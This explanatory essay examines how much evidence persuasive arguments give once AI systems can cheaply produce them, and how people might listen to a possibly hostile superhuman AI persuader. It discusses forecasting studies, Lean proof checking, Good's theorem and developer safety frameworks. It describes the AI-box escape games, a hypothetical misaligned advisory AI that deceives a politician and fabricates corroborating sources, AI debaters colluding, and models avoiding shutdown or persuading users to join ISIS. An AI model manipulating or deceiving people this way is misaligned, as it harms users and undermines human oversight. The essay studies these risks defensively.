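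In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training produces AI systems with strange goals that nobody chose, much as evolution produced people who love ice cream. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the comparison fails because evolution can adjust only an animal's genes, which hold little of what its brain will learn, whereas AI training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They also say that the book's examples of bad behaviour, such as blackmail and antisemitism, look human rather than alien, and that companies can fix problems as they appear because AI will gain power gradually. Their main complaint is that the theory makes no predictions that anyone could test before it is too late.

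Readers objected to this reply. One said that some dangers would appear only in very capable systems, so a lack of evidence from weaker ones proves little. Another said that it hardly matters whether an AI's goals are alien, because a superintelligent person with ordinary selfish goals would be dangerous too. Trammell's model lacks this kind of exchange, in which critics read to the end and published their reasons.

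The authors had an unusual motive to respond, because they founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI. Their essay opens by saying that critics think their work will destroy the world. The argument drew a detailed answer once it threatened a business, as also happened with climate change.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) went beyond rebuttal and set out their own position. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They neither expect superintelligence to remake society nor defend the status quo. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They also see AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers pulling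 further ahead of its performance on open-ended ones. A developed alternative like this is more useful to a listener than another list of objections, because people can compare both it and the superintelligence account with events as they unfold.

The debate now also attracts political funding, as titotal predicted it would once regulation threatened profits. In August 2025, a political fund called Leading the Future announced that it had more than $100 million to spend against strict AI rules. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

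These sums closed the gap in political campaigning, and may have reversed it. They have probably done less to increase the supply of careful arguments, because a company that wants to defeat a bill can warn about lost jobs or Chinese competition without discussing extinction. Sceptics now have a few thorough statements of their case, from a company's founders and from academic researchers, but they still have nothing like the network of full-time staff that titotal described on the other side.

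### What happened when sceptics stayed to the end

Trammell's model suggests a test in which people who would normally leave are paid to stay and hear the whole case. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has twice done something close to this.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some of them specialists in various risks and the others "superforecasters", who have unusually good records at predicting world events. It gave them incentives to share persuasive arguments, but the two groups' views hardly converged. The Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* gives the median estimates of AI causing human extinction by 2100 as 3% for the specialists and 0.38% for the superforecasters. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants were new to the subject, and that they had too little time to absorb it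 in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions.

The institute therefore ran a more intensive exchange in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks the two groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds.

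| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI outdoing people at over 95% of economically important mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of extinction or another very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
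| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Eight weeks of argument barely changed the sceptics' estimate. The concerned group's estimate fell by five percentage points, but the arguments may not have been responsible. Of the six members who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. The concerned group's odds of catastrophe were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end.

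Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain their disagreement. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use for predicting the future, and said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour in real systems. The sceptics' starting comparison was how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group's was what happened to large mammals when humans arrived.

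One of the best questions Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether independent testers would discover by 2030 that an AI system could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. But they calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers had changed their minds. That is reasonable if those peers examine the evidence independently, but if they are all waiting for one another, nobody in the group may change their mind.

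These sceptics heard out the case and weren't persuaded, so agreement among people who already work on AI risk is a poor guide to how everyone would react to the arguments. But the institute chose the sceptics because they disagreed strongly, so their reactions don't show how a random person would react either. The concerned group was just as selected, since its members came through Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and the surrounding community. The superforecasters of 2022 are a better sample because their tournament also covered pandemics, climate change and nuclear war, but they spent less time on AI.

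This kind of stubbornness also occurs outside debates about AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had done joint research with their opponents. Asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated.

A record of accurate predictions might settle the matter if arguments don't. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave an average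 probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the specialists 24.6%.

This is some evidence against the sceptics' view of how fast AI moves. It doesn't show that they were wrong about extinction, which also depends on what capable systems do and how people respond. Across all 38 questions, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the most accurate forecasters were about as worried about long-term risks as the least accurate. The tournament's next large set of questions will have answers in 2030.

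## What an argument is worth when a convincing case can be made for anything

Few critics of the case for AI risk were willing to spend years on careful arguments. AI systems make some of that work faster, since they can draft a case for any position in minutes. Listeners will hear more arguments, but they will learn less from the fact that someone produced one.

In Yudkowsky's parable, the hired arguer's conclusion is no evidence about the diamond if the bids are unrelated to what the boxes contain. dkl9 (2023) replied in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that this overlooks how hard it is to argue convincingly. Anyone can write down a conclusion, but for many false claims an arguer with ordinary resources can't make a convincing case. Being convinced is therefore usually some evidence for a claim, even if the arguer chose the claim in advance. dkl9 adds that listeners who are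 convinced of false claims just as easily are "convinced by the wrong things".

### How search uses up the evidence

The reply depends on the arguer having only ordinary resources. In the earlier example of a speaker who tests arguments before presenting one, being convinced was almost worthless as evidence after 100 attempts. An AI system can make such a search cheaply by testing its drafts on a model of the listener. More generally, suppose each attempt has a probability p of convincing the listener if the claim is true, and a smaller probability q if it is false. If the system makes n attempts, which succeed or fail independently, the likelihood ratio from a convincing argument is

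(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)

The top line is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds when the claim is true, and the bottom line is the same chance when it is false. The table uses invented figures of 10% for p and 1% for q.

| Attempts | Chance of finding a convincing argument if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 10 |
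| 10 | 65% | 10% | 6.8 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1.0 |

Ten attempts do limited harm, because they raise the chance of finding a convincing argument by fairly similar factors for true and false claims. With more attempts, the chance for a true claim has little room to rise, while the chance for a false one keeps growing.

A failed search becomes more informative as it gets longer, though persuaders seldom report one. If the system made 100 attempts and none convinced the listener, the odds on the claim should fall by a factor of nearly 14,000.

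A listener who knew the number of attempts could correct for it. Suppose the system stops at its first success. An argument found on the first attempt multiplies the odds by 10. One found on the 25th leaves them almost unchanged, and one found on the 50th divides them by about 11.

For the same reason, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, want scientists to disclose how many analyses they tried. In their illustration, 2% of spurious results and 90% of genuine ones look convincing, so a convincing result from a single analysis has a likelihood ratio of 45. If the researcher can pick the best of 20 analyses, a spurious result will look convincing a third of the time, and the ratio falls to 2.7.

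The likelihood ratio depends heavily on the assumption that the drafts are independent. If 100 drafts by the same model only restate ten different cases, the ratio is closer to 6.8 than 1.6. Some false claims may also have no convincing case in their favor. If this is true of half of false claims, the ratio never falls below 2, however long the search. The experiments on AI persuasion provide little evidence of how common such claims are, because they mostly gave the AI one conversation with each listener.

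### What the argument contains

The reader of a convincing argument learns its premises and steps, and also learns that a convincing argument exists. If a system searched long enough to find the argument, the reader learns nothing from its existence, because the system would have found a convincing one whether or not the conclusion was true. But the search doesn't affect whether the steps are valid.

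At the end of the essay, dkl9 admits that the conclusion may have come before the reasons for it, and asks whether the reader is convinced anyway. A reader who has followed the reasoning about probabilities can still be convinced, because that reasoning doesn't depend on dkl9's motives.

Selected facts can mislead, as in paltering. But if a deduction is valid and its premises are true, its conclusion is true no matter what the speaker left out.

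Better writing adds no evidence. Kamitani and Shirakawa point out that processing recorded data can't add information about the question, however much it improves the presentation. If an AI writes ten fluent essays using only the same three news reports, the essays contain no more evidence than the reports.

Checking an argument's steps helps only as far as the check is reliable. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models each write dozens or hundreds of programs for the same task, kept the programs that passed a short list of tests, and ran those through a much longer list. Weaker models' programs failed the longer list more often. Many of these models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten and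 sometimes zero. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes the short list on a hard task is more likely to be wrong.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a formula for the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose a checker passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If a model is right half the time, about 5% of the answers that pass are wrong. If it is right only 5% of the time, about 49% are wrong. An answer that passes is therefore less likely to be right when the model is rarely right.

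A check stays useful if the persuader can't test drafts against it. Suppose a listener has a second check that passes 90% of arguments for true claims and 20% of arguments for false ones, whether or not they are convincing. After the persuader has made 1,000 attempts, being convinced is worthless as evidence, but passing this check still multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4.5. If the persuader can also test its drafts against the check, an argument that convinces the listener and passes the check multiplies those odds by only about 1.2. Kamitani and Shirakawa therefore recommend keeping the verifier out of the process that produces the arguments.

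### A proof that nobody had read

Stroebl and colleagues make an exception for proof checkers, because a sound one never accepts a wrong proof. Lean, which many mathematicians use, is a computer language for writing proofs and a program that checks them. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People used to translate ordinary proofs into this form by hand, which took about 20 years of human labour for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres. In 2026 Anthropic's AI translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines.

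On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that encodes the prime numbers. He had found it working with Anthropic's model Claude. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved this conjecture every year and are almost always wrong. Mathematicians also had very little to persuade them, because Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper explaining the argument.

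The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed full confidence in the proof after a day, although nobody could have read the code in that time. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. The results of these checks don't depend on how many earlier attempts failed or who wanted the hypothesis to be true.

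A long search might find a bug in the checker instead of a proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that some people began to worry about this in 2026, as AI systems wrote longer proofs and became very good at finding bugs. He hasn't seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. He responded to the worry by writing a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. It was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

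Readers still have to check that the formal statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A Lean version that carelessly allows zero is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so Lean would reject any proof of it. But a mistake can also make the formal statement easier to prove than the real theorem, and Lean would then accept a proof that shows less than readers think.

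In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. According to the Xena post, for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise. Still, a reader who knows only that a paper has Lean code doesn't know what the computer checked.

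Checking the statement can also be a lot of work. Another company's AI formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem whose essential definitions take about 5,600 lines. The post's author hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the hardest of these definitions.

### Predictions, rival cases and refusals

Few claims about politics, history or medicine can be verified with a proof checker, but some imply predictions. A persuader can't choose an argument because it fits events that haven't happened yet. If an event has a 90% chance if a theory is true and a 30% chance if the alternative is true, seeing it happen triples the odds on the theory, however many drafts the persuader discarded.

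Persuaders can still select among their predictions after the event. They could tell half their listeners that a share price will rise and the other half that it will fall, then repeat this with the half that received the correct prediction. After five rounds, one listener in 32 has seen five correct predictions. Listeners can rule this out only if they can see every prediction the persuader made.

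A listener can also compare the best case for a claim with the best case against it. Suppose each side makes the same number of attempts, with the same 10% and 1% chances of success as before.

| Attempts by each side | Only the right side finds a convincing case | Only the wrong side does | Both sides do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 59% | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.002% | 63% |
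| 1,000 | 0.004% | almost never | almost always |

If only one side finds a convincing case after ten attempts each, that side is about 18 times as likely to be right as wrong. After 100 attempts each, it is more than 20,000 times as likely. Moderate searching therefore helps a listener who hears both sides, although it hurts one who hears only one advocate. After 1,000 attempts each, both sides nearly always have a convincing case, so the listener has to judge which is better. The listener also has to know that both sides searched equally hard.

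If an AI system usually declines to argue for false claims, its agreement to argue for a claim is some evidence that the claim is true. Suppose it agrees to argue for 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Its agreement then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by almost 5, however much the argument is redrafted afterwards. GPT-5.2 usually declined to promote conspiracy theories, but three other leading models usually agreed. Someone who wants to promote a false claim can use a model that agrees, and readers of the finished text won't know that another model refused.

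### When papers become cheap to write

Theoretical computer scientists have already had to change their rules because arguments have become so easy to produce. STOC, one of their leading conferences, lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them.

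Under the new rules, which the organisers call experiments, nobody can be an author of more than five submissions. STOC also requires human authors to put their names to their papers, post them publicly and submit a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper because of a poor talk, without considering the paper's technical merits.

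The video tests the author's understanding, and a theorem can be true even if its author can't explain it. The organisers say they are worried about the volume of submissions, mediocre papers and speakers who can't answer basic questions. The video is a sensible test for these problems, because explaining a proof is much easier for someone who understands it. But authors can use AI to prepare the talk and record it as often as they like, and a recording doesn't show whether they can answer a question they haven't prepared for.

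Limits on submissions can also keep out good work. ICLR, a machine learning conference, is limiting submissions of papers that have no reviewer among their authors. The previous year, it rejected a quarter of such papers without a full review. It accepted the others about half as often as papers with an author on the programme committee, but says many of them were excellent.

### Living among advocates

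Centuries of living among lawyers, preachers and advertisers may have prepared people to cope with AI persuaders. Kamitani and Shirakawa agree that selection is older than AI, since scientists were already reporting the best of many analyses, but they think AI matters because it lets people do this with almost no effort.

How much listeners lose depends on how much evidence a convincing argument used to provide. Alexander already treated a convincing book about ancient history as no evidence, so he loses nothing if such books become more common. The loss is greater where writing a plausible case used to require knowledge. Kamitani and Shirakawa cite an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which reviewers mistook 32% of scientific abstracts written by ChatGPT for genuine ones. Even if the reviewers had recognised every genuine abstract, a verdict of "genuine" would have had a likelihood ratio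 of only about 3. If a cheat could generate five abstracts and submit one that would pass, the ratio would be at most about 1.2.

When a polished case took months of work, its existence showed that a capable person thought the claim was worth the effort, or that someone would pay for the work. Now that such cases are easy to produce, a claim can have one even if no capable person believes it. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) notes that when arguments take almost no effort to produce, their persuasiveness is what matters.

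Listeners also benefit when arguments are easier to produce, because they can ask for the opposing case whenever they want. AI systems can't yet convince everyone of everything. In the experiments against champion debaters, just over half of the people who had opposed a policy still didn't support it after talking to an AI. But each of them had only one conversation, and the AI hadn't first tested a hundred versions of its argument on a model of that person.

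## How to listen to a persuader that may be hostile and superhuman

If an AI system can make a convincing case for almost anything, some people might do better to refuse to listen to it. Standard decision theory seems to rule this out. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of an ideal reasoner's decision, so an ideal reasoner has no reason to turn down an argument, even from a liar.

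### Good's theorem

Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates the theorem with a race between two horses that are equally likely to win. A bet on either horse wins $1 or loses $2. A bettor would lose 50 cents on average, so it is better not to bet. But horse A has a 75% chance of winning in the rain, and horse B has a 75% chance in sunshine. A bettor who first hears an accurate weather forecast can bet on the likelier winner and gain 25 cents on average.

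The general proof, which Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out step by step, compares two ways of choosing. Someone who decides now has to pick one option without knowing what they would have heard. Someone who listens first can pick the best option for each possible report:

Σₖ P(k) maxⱼ U(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ P(k) U(j, k)

Here P(k) is the probability of hearing report k, and U(j, k) is the expected value of option j given that report. The left side is the value of listening first. It is never smaller than the right side, because a listener can always ignore the report and choose as they would have without it. The two sides are equal only if one option is best whatever the report. Torsell says that Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

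The theorem also covers filtered evidence, as long as the listener treats the speaker's choice of what to say as the evidence. The judge who knew how the prosecutor had designed the investigation got as many verdicts right with the investigation as without it.

### Where the theorem fails

Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the proof assumes people are certain they will revise their beliefs correctly and then choose the best option. He imagines a prisoner who believes that his captor is about to put a worm in his brain. The worm will make him respond to any experiment as if it had come out the other way. This prisoner would be better off without the experiment.

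Ordinary overreaction can have the same effect. In one of Neth's examples, Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin that may be biased. She thinks the second toss has a two-thirds chance of matching the first. A small bet wins or loses $1, and a large one wins $2 or loses $10. If she sees the first toss and reasons correctly, she will make a small bet on a match and gain 33 cents on average. But if she overreacts and becomes more than 90% sure of a match, she will prefer the large bet, which loses $2 on average. If she thinks there is more than a one-in-seven chance that she will overreact, she should refuse to see the first toss. This is true even if she would have reasoned perfectly, because she can't be sure of that beforehand.

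Neth applies this to manipulative people and to social media feeds. Even if everything we learn from them is true, we may reasonably suspect that we won't respond correctly to information that somebody chose in order to influence us.

Learning something must also leave the rest of the situation unchanged. Skyrms mentions a film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check that it is dry. A persuader who knows that someone will listen can prepare for that person, so agreeing to listen may change what the persuader says.

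In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a case where following advice leads to a worse choice. A psychologist puts $1 in whichever of two boxes she predicts a person would pick without help. A note names the box with the money and is 90% likely to be right. Someone who ignores the note can expect to get the dollar, while someone who follows it gets 90 cents on average. In *The Value of Biased Information*, Das argues that free evidence from a biased inquiry can be worth refusing even for people who update correctly, if their evidence can include facts about the outside world.

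Good's theorem also measures the value of information by the listener's own probabilities, so someone who is wrong about how the evidence was filtered will expect to gain from listening and may lose.

### A rule for following advice

Ann's choice is an example of a simple rule. Suppose an adviser is hostile with probability q. Following good advice gains B, following hostile advice costs L, and ignoring the adviser gains and costs nothing. The listener should follow the advice only if

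(1 − q)B > qL

For Ann, q is the chance that she overreacts, and L is six times B, so her limit for q is one in seven. If q is 5%, following the advice is worthwhile only if L is less than 19 times B. Advice that would gain $1,000 is then worth following only if the hostile version would cost less than $19,000. The limit for L is 99 times B if q is 1%, and 4 times B if q is 20%.

The rule has no term for how convincing the advice is. A convincing argument matters only if it changes q, and it can't do that if a hostile adviser would have been equally convincing. In that case the listener can decide before the conversation starts. That is also the safest time to estimate B and L, since a good persuader could exaggerate the benefit until almost any risk seemed acceptable.

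A good record may not lower q much either, because a hostile adviser can wait for an important decision before giving bad advice. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of advisers are hostile, and that these give good advice on 19 decisions out of 20 and bad advice on the one with the most at stake. Overall, only 1 piece of advice in 400 is bad, and at that rate L could safely be up to 399 times B. But for the biggest decisions q is still 5%, so L can be only up to 19 times B.

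*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post from early 2026, describes a hypothetical politician who is advised by such an AI. The politician once ignored the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Later the AI falsely reports that a longtime adviser is disloyal. Staff, a think tank report and letters from constituents all seem to confirm it, but the AI has shaped all of them. Many of the AI's earlier surprising claims were true, and the politician has no particular reason to doubt this one more. Jones and colleagues did find that a record of helpful advice increased an AI's influence more than it increased a human adviser's.

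Checking advice before acting on it raises the limit. Suppose a check passes 90% of good advice and 20% of hostile advice, and the adviser can't practise against it. If q is 5%, the best policy depends on how much is at stake.

| Loss from hostile advice | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Less than about 2.4 times B | Follow the advice without checking |
| Between about 2.4 and 85 times B | Follow it only if it passes the check |
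| More than about 85 times B | Don't follow it |

When little is at stake, the harm the check does by rejecting good advice outweighs the benefit of stopping bad advice. Advice that passes the check is still too risky to follow when the possible loss is huge.

### The AI-box games and other early warnings

One early proposal for controlling an advanced AI was to keep it in a sealed computer and communicate with it only by text. Supporters said they could simply refuse to let the AI out, whatever it said. In 2002 Yudkowsky offered to play the AI for at least two hours against people who believed this, and to pay them $10 or $20 if they didn't let him out. His first two opponents, Nathan Russell and David McFadzean, both let him out. He later played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two.

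The players agreed to keep the conversations secret, and Yudkowsky has refused to explain how he won. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Other people have since played the game, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is one gatekeeper's account of losing.

The rules Yudkowsky wrote after the first two games remove most of the defences a real listener would have. Gatekeepers must keep talking and can't consult friends. If they ask for a week to think, the person playing the AI can announce that a week has passed. That person also decides the result of any test the gatekeeper proposes. The games therefore tested whether someone could hold out by willpower alone. Yudkowsky suggested a committee of gatekeepers who would all have to agree, but said he didn't have time to try it himself.

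By 2020, people worried about AI were also discussing less dramatic possibilities, such as software that coaches a human persuader, or chatbots that learn from millions of conversations. One view was that such tools would improve gradually and that defences would improve too. But even a small decline in public judgement could make society slower to notice other dangers.

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes thought that people had probably evolved to resist manipulation by strangers, so short conversations shouldn't change their minds about important things. But friends and partners influence people much more than advertisements do, and AI could supply unlimited amounts of that kind of personal attention. In one of her scenarios, an assistant is reliable about everyday matters that people can check, so they come to trust it on questions they can't.

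Barnes gave a 30% chance that such an assistant would be possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. She gave 15% to a much stronger persuader, one that could get half the people it spoke with to trust it above all other sources for the next few days, even after a warning that it might be lying. She called these "very made-up numbers". She also thought the whole threat was perhaps a tenth as large as the threat from more standard ways AI might escape human control.

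### Comparing ways to listen

The table compares seven policies that a listener could adopt. Most can be combined.

| Policy | What it can prevent | Main cost | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not listening | All influence from that conversation | Loses good advice and true warnings | Theory only |
| Hearing an opponent too | Omissions and mistakes the opponent can expose | Time, and the wrong side may argue better | Experiments, with mixed results |
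| Limiting length and speed | A flood of claims | Loses explanations that need more space | One experiment |
| Fixing beforehand what would change one's mind | A persuader choosing the standard of proof | May exclude good reasons nobody foresaw | Only proposed |
| Waiting before acting | Decisions made while the effect is strongest | Too slow for emergencies | Indirect |
| Checking claims against outcomes | Trust in an adviser that is often wrong | Outcomes may arrive too late | Experiments |
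| Having trusted people or tools examine the argument first | Tricks and errors the listener would miss | Delay, and they can be fooled too | Mostly proposed |

Hearing a debate has helped human judges more than hearing only one side, but the opponent must be able to expose the persuader and must want to. If both are AI systems with similar goals, they may cooperate instead. The 2026 forum post adds that a listener who sees two trusted AIs contradict each other may dismiss the contradiction as an ordinary mistake, or just switch from trusting one to trusting the other.

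Limits on length and speed removed the AI's lead over champion debaters but left most of its influence. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, the limits reduced the AI's persuasive effect of nearly 14 points by about 4.

The AI-box games suggest that resolving not to be convinced may fail. A rule that depends on something outside the conversation should be harder to argue away. For example, someone could decide to transfer money only after their bank confirms the request by phone. Nobody seems to have tested whether such rules hold up against an AI persuader, which could argue that the present case is an exception.

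Some indirect evidence supports waiting, since most of the effect of talking to an AI faded within months. But the effect of human persuasion faded too, and the effects of good arguments may fade as quickly as those of bad ones. So waiting doesn't by itself separate true claims from false ones, though it gives the listener time to check them. Waiting also works only if the listener stays away from the persuader. Barnes points out that a persuader doesn't need a permanent effect if the listener trusts it enough to come back before the effect wears off.

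Feedback protected people from an AI that had always been wrong, but not from one that had been right until the last question. Checking outcomes is therefore a better defence against an incompetent adviser than against a patient hostile one. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the strategy most associated with successful persuasion, and that people who scored high on a measure of how much they enjoy thinking resisted best. These are only correlations, but unexpected praise from an adviser may be a reason to slow down.

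Asking several people to examine an argument helps most if they make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer approves 90% of good advice and 60% of hostile advice. If three reviewers judge independently and advice is accepted only when all three approve it, they will accept 73% of the good advice and 22% of the hostile advice. But if all three fall for a well-made argument for the same reason, the extra reviewers add almost no protection.

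Barnes also proposed AI tools that would identify and filter out manipulative content. But *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) warns that there may be no clear line between manipulation and rational persuasion, and gives the selective use of facts to support a case as an example. A tool that checks facts could catch invented statistics but would not flag a speech like the clever arguer's, in which every sentence is true.

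### What developers and governments are doing

AI companies have disagreed about whether to test for persuasion before they release a model. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its safety framework tracks. It said that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It also mentioned its support for state laws on recording where AI content comes from. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, found OpenAI's argument unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

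Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind 2025). This is a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Google DeepMind (2026) describes tests in which researchers measure people's attitudes and then randomly assign them to one of three groups. One group uses no AI, one uses a model that the researchers explicitly steer, and one uses a model that they don't. The researchers then measure attitudes again, along with behaviour. The tests cover both how well manipulation works and how readily a model attempts it.

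Google DeepMind's current policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), classes harmful manipulation as misuse, in which a person uses the model to harm others. That category doesn't fit a model that manipulates its own users for its own ends. The framework also lets the company consider what other public models can do, on the grounds that releasing another model adds little risk if those already available are equally capable and have few safeguards. This is true of any single release, but if every company reasoned this way, none would have to add safeguards.

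OpenAI has since listed harmful manipulation as a risk again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a California law. The framework sets capability levels for cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. Monitoring may catch an influence campaign that uses thousands of accounts, but it seems less likely to catch an assistant that misleads one official about one decision.

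Other researchers test whether a model will try to persuade people of harmful things at all. This is useful because a very persuasive model that refuses is less dangerous than a moderately persuasive one that agrees. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, introduced such a test and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro would try to persuade a user to join ISIS. Safeguards stopped other models, but they could fail if someone retrained the model to get round them.

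A government can't use these tests to decide whether to trust an assistant that has given its staff good advice for a year. The 2026 forum post suggests using several AI systems with conflicting goals, positioned to report one another's lies. It also recommends against giving one system a large memory shared across the government, because copies of that system could then coordinate a deception more easily. Outside researchers could test models for honesty and publicise any lies they find. The post doesn't report a trial of these measures and says they probably wouldn't be enough.

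### The cost of ignoring a true warning

A listener who refuses all advice from a source that is hostile 5% of the time avoids 5 pieces of bad advice in every 100 but loses 95 good ones. For most everyday questions, that loss outweighs the protection. The forum post argues that people and organisations that distrust capable AI systems will also move more slowly than more trusting competitors, and may lose out to them. Competition could therefore push people to drop their precautions even when they know the risk.

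Warnings are a special case, because ignoring a true one can be disastrous. Suppose an AI system warns the operators of a chemical plant about an explosion that would cost $50 million, and advises them to shut the plant for a day, which would cost $1 million (the figures are invented). Even if the operators think there is a 90% chance that the warning is a hostile trick, they should shut the plant. Shutting it has a 10% chance of saving $49 million and a 90% chance of wasting $1 million, so it saves $4 million on average.

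Now suppose the system gives the same warning but asks for control of the plant's safety valves, which a hostile system could use to do $500 million of damage. Even if the chance of hostility is 10%, the operators should refuse, because the expected loss of $50 million is more than the expected gain of $45 million. They can still take the warning seriously by shutting the plant or sending an inspector. Listeners can often accept that a danger may be real and still choose their own response to it. A hostile system could exploit this policy by raising false alarms until the operators stopped responding, so the operators would need to keep a record of how its warnings turned out.

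Refusing to listen can also leave people more dependent on the sources they already trust. Barnes worried that groups would fear manipulation by other people's AI systems and so hear only content that matched their own ideology, until they could hardly cooperate with outsiders. If a group's own assistant were the hostile one, outsiders would be best placed to notice, but the group would no longer be hearing their arguments.
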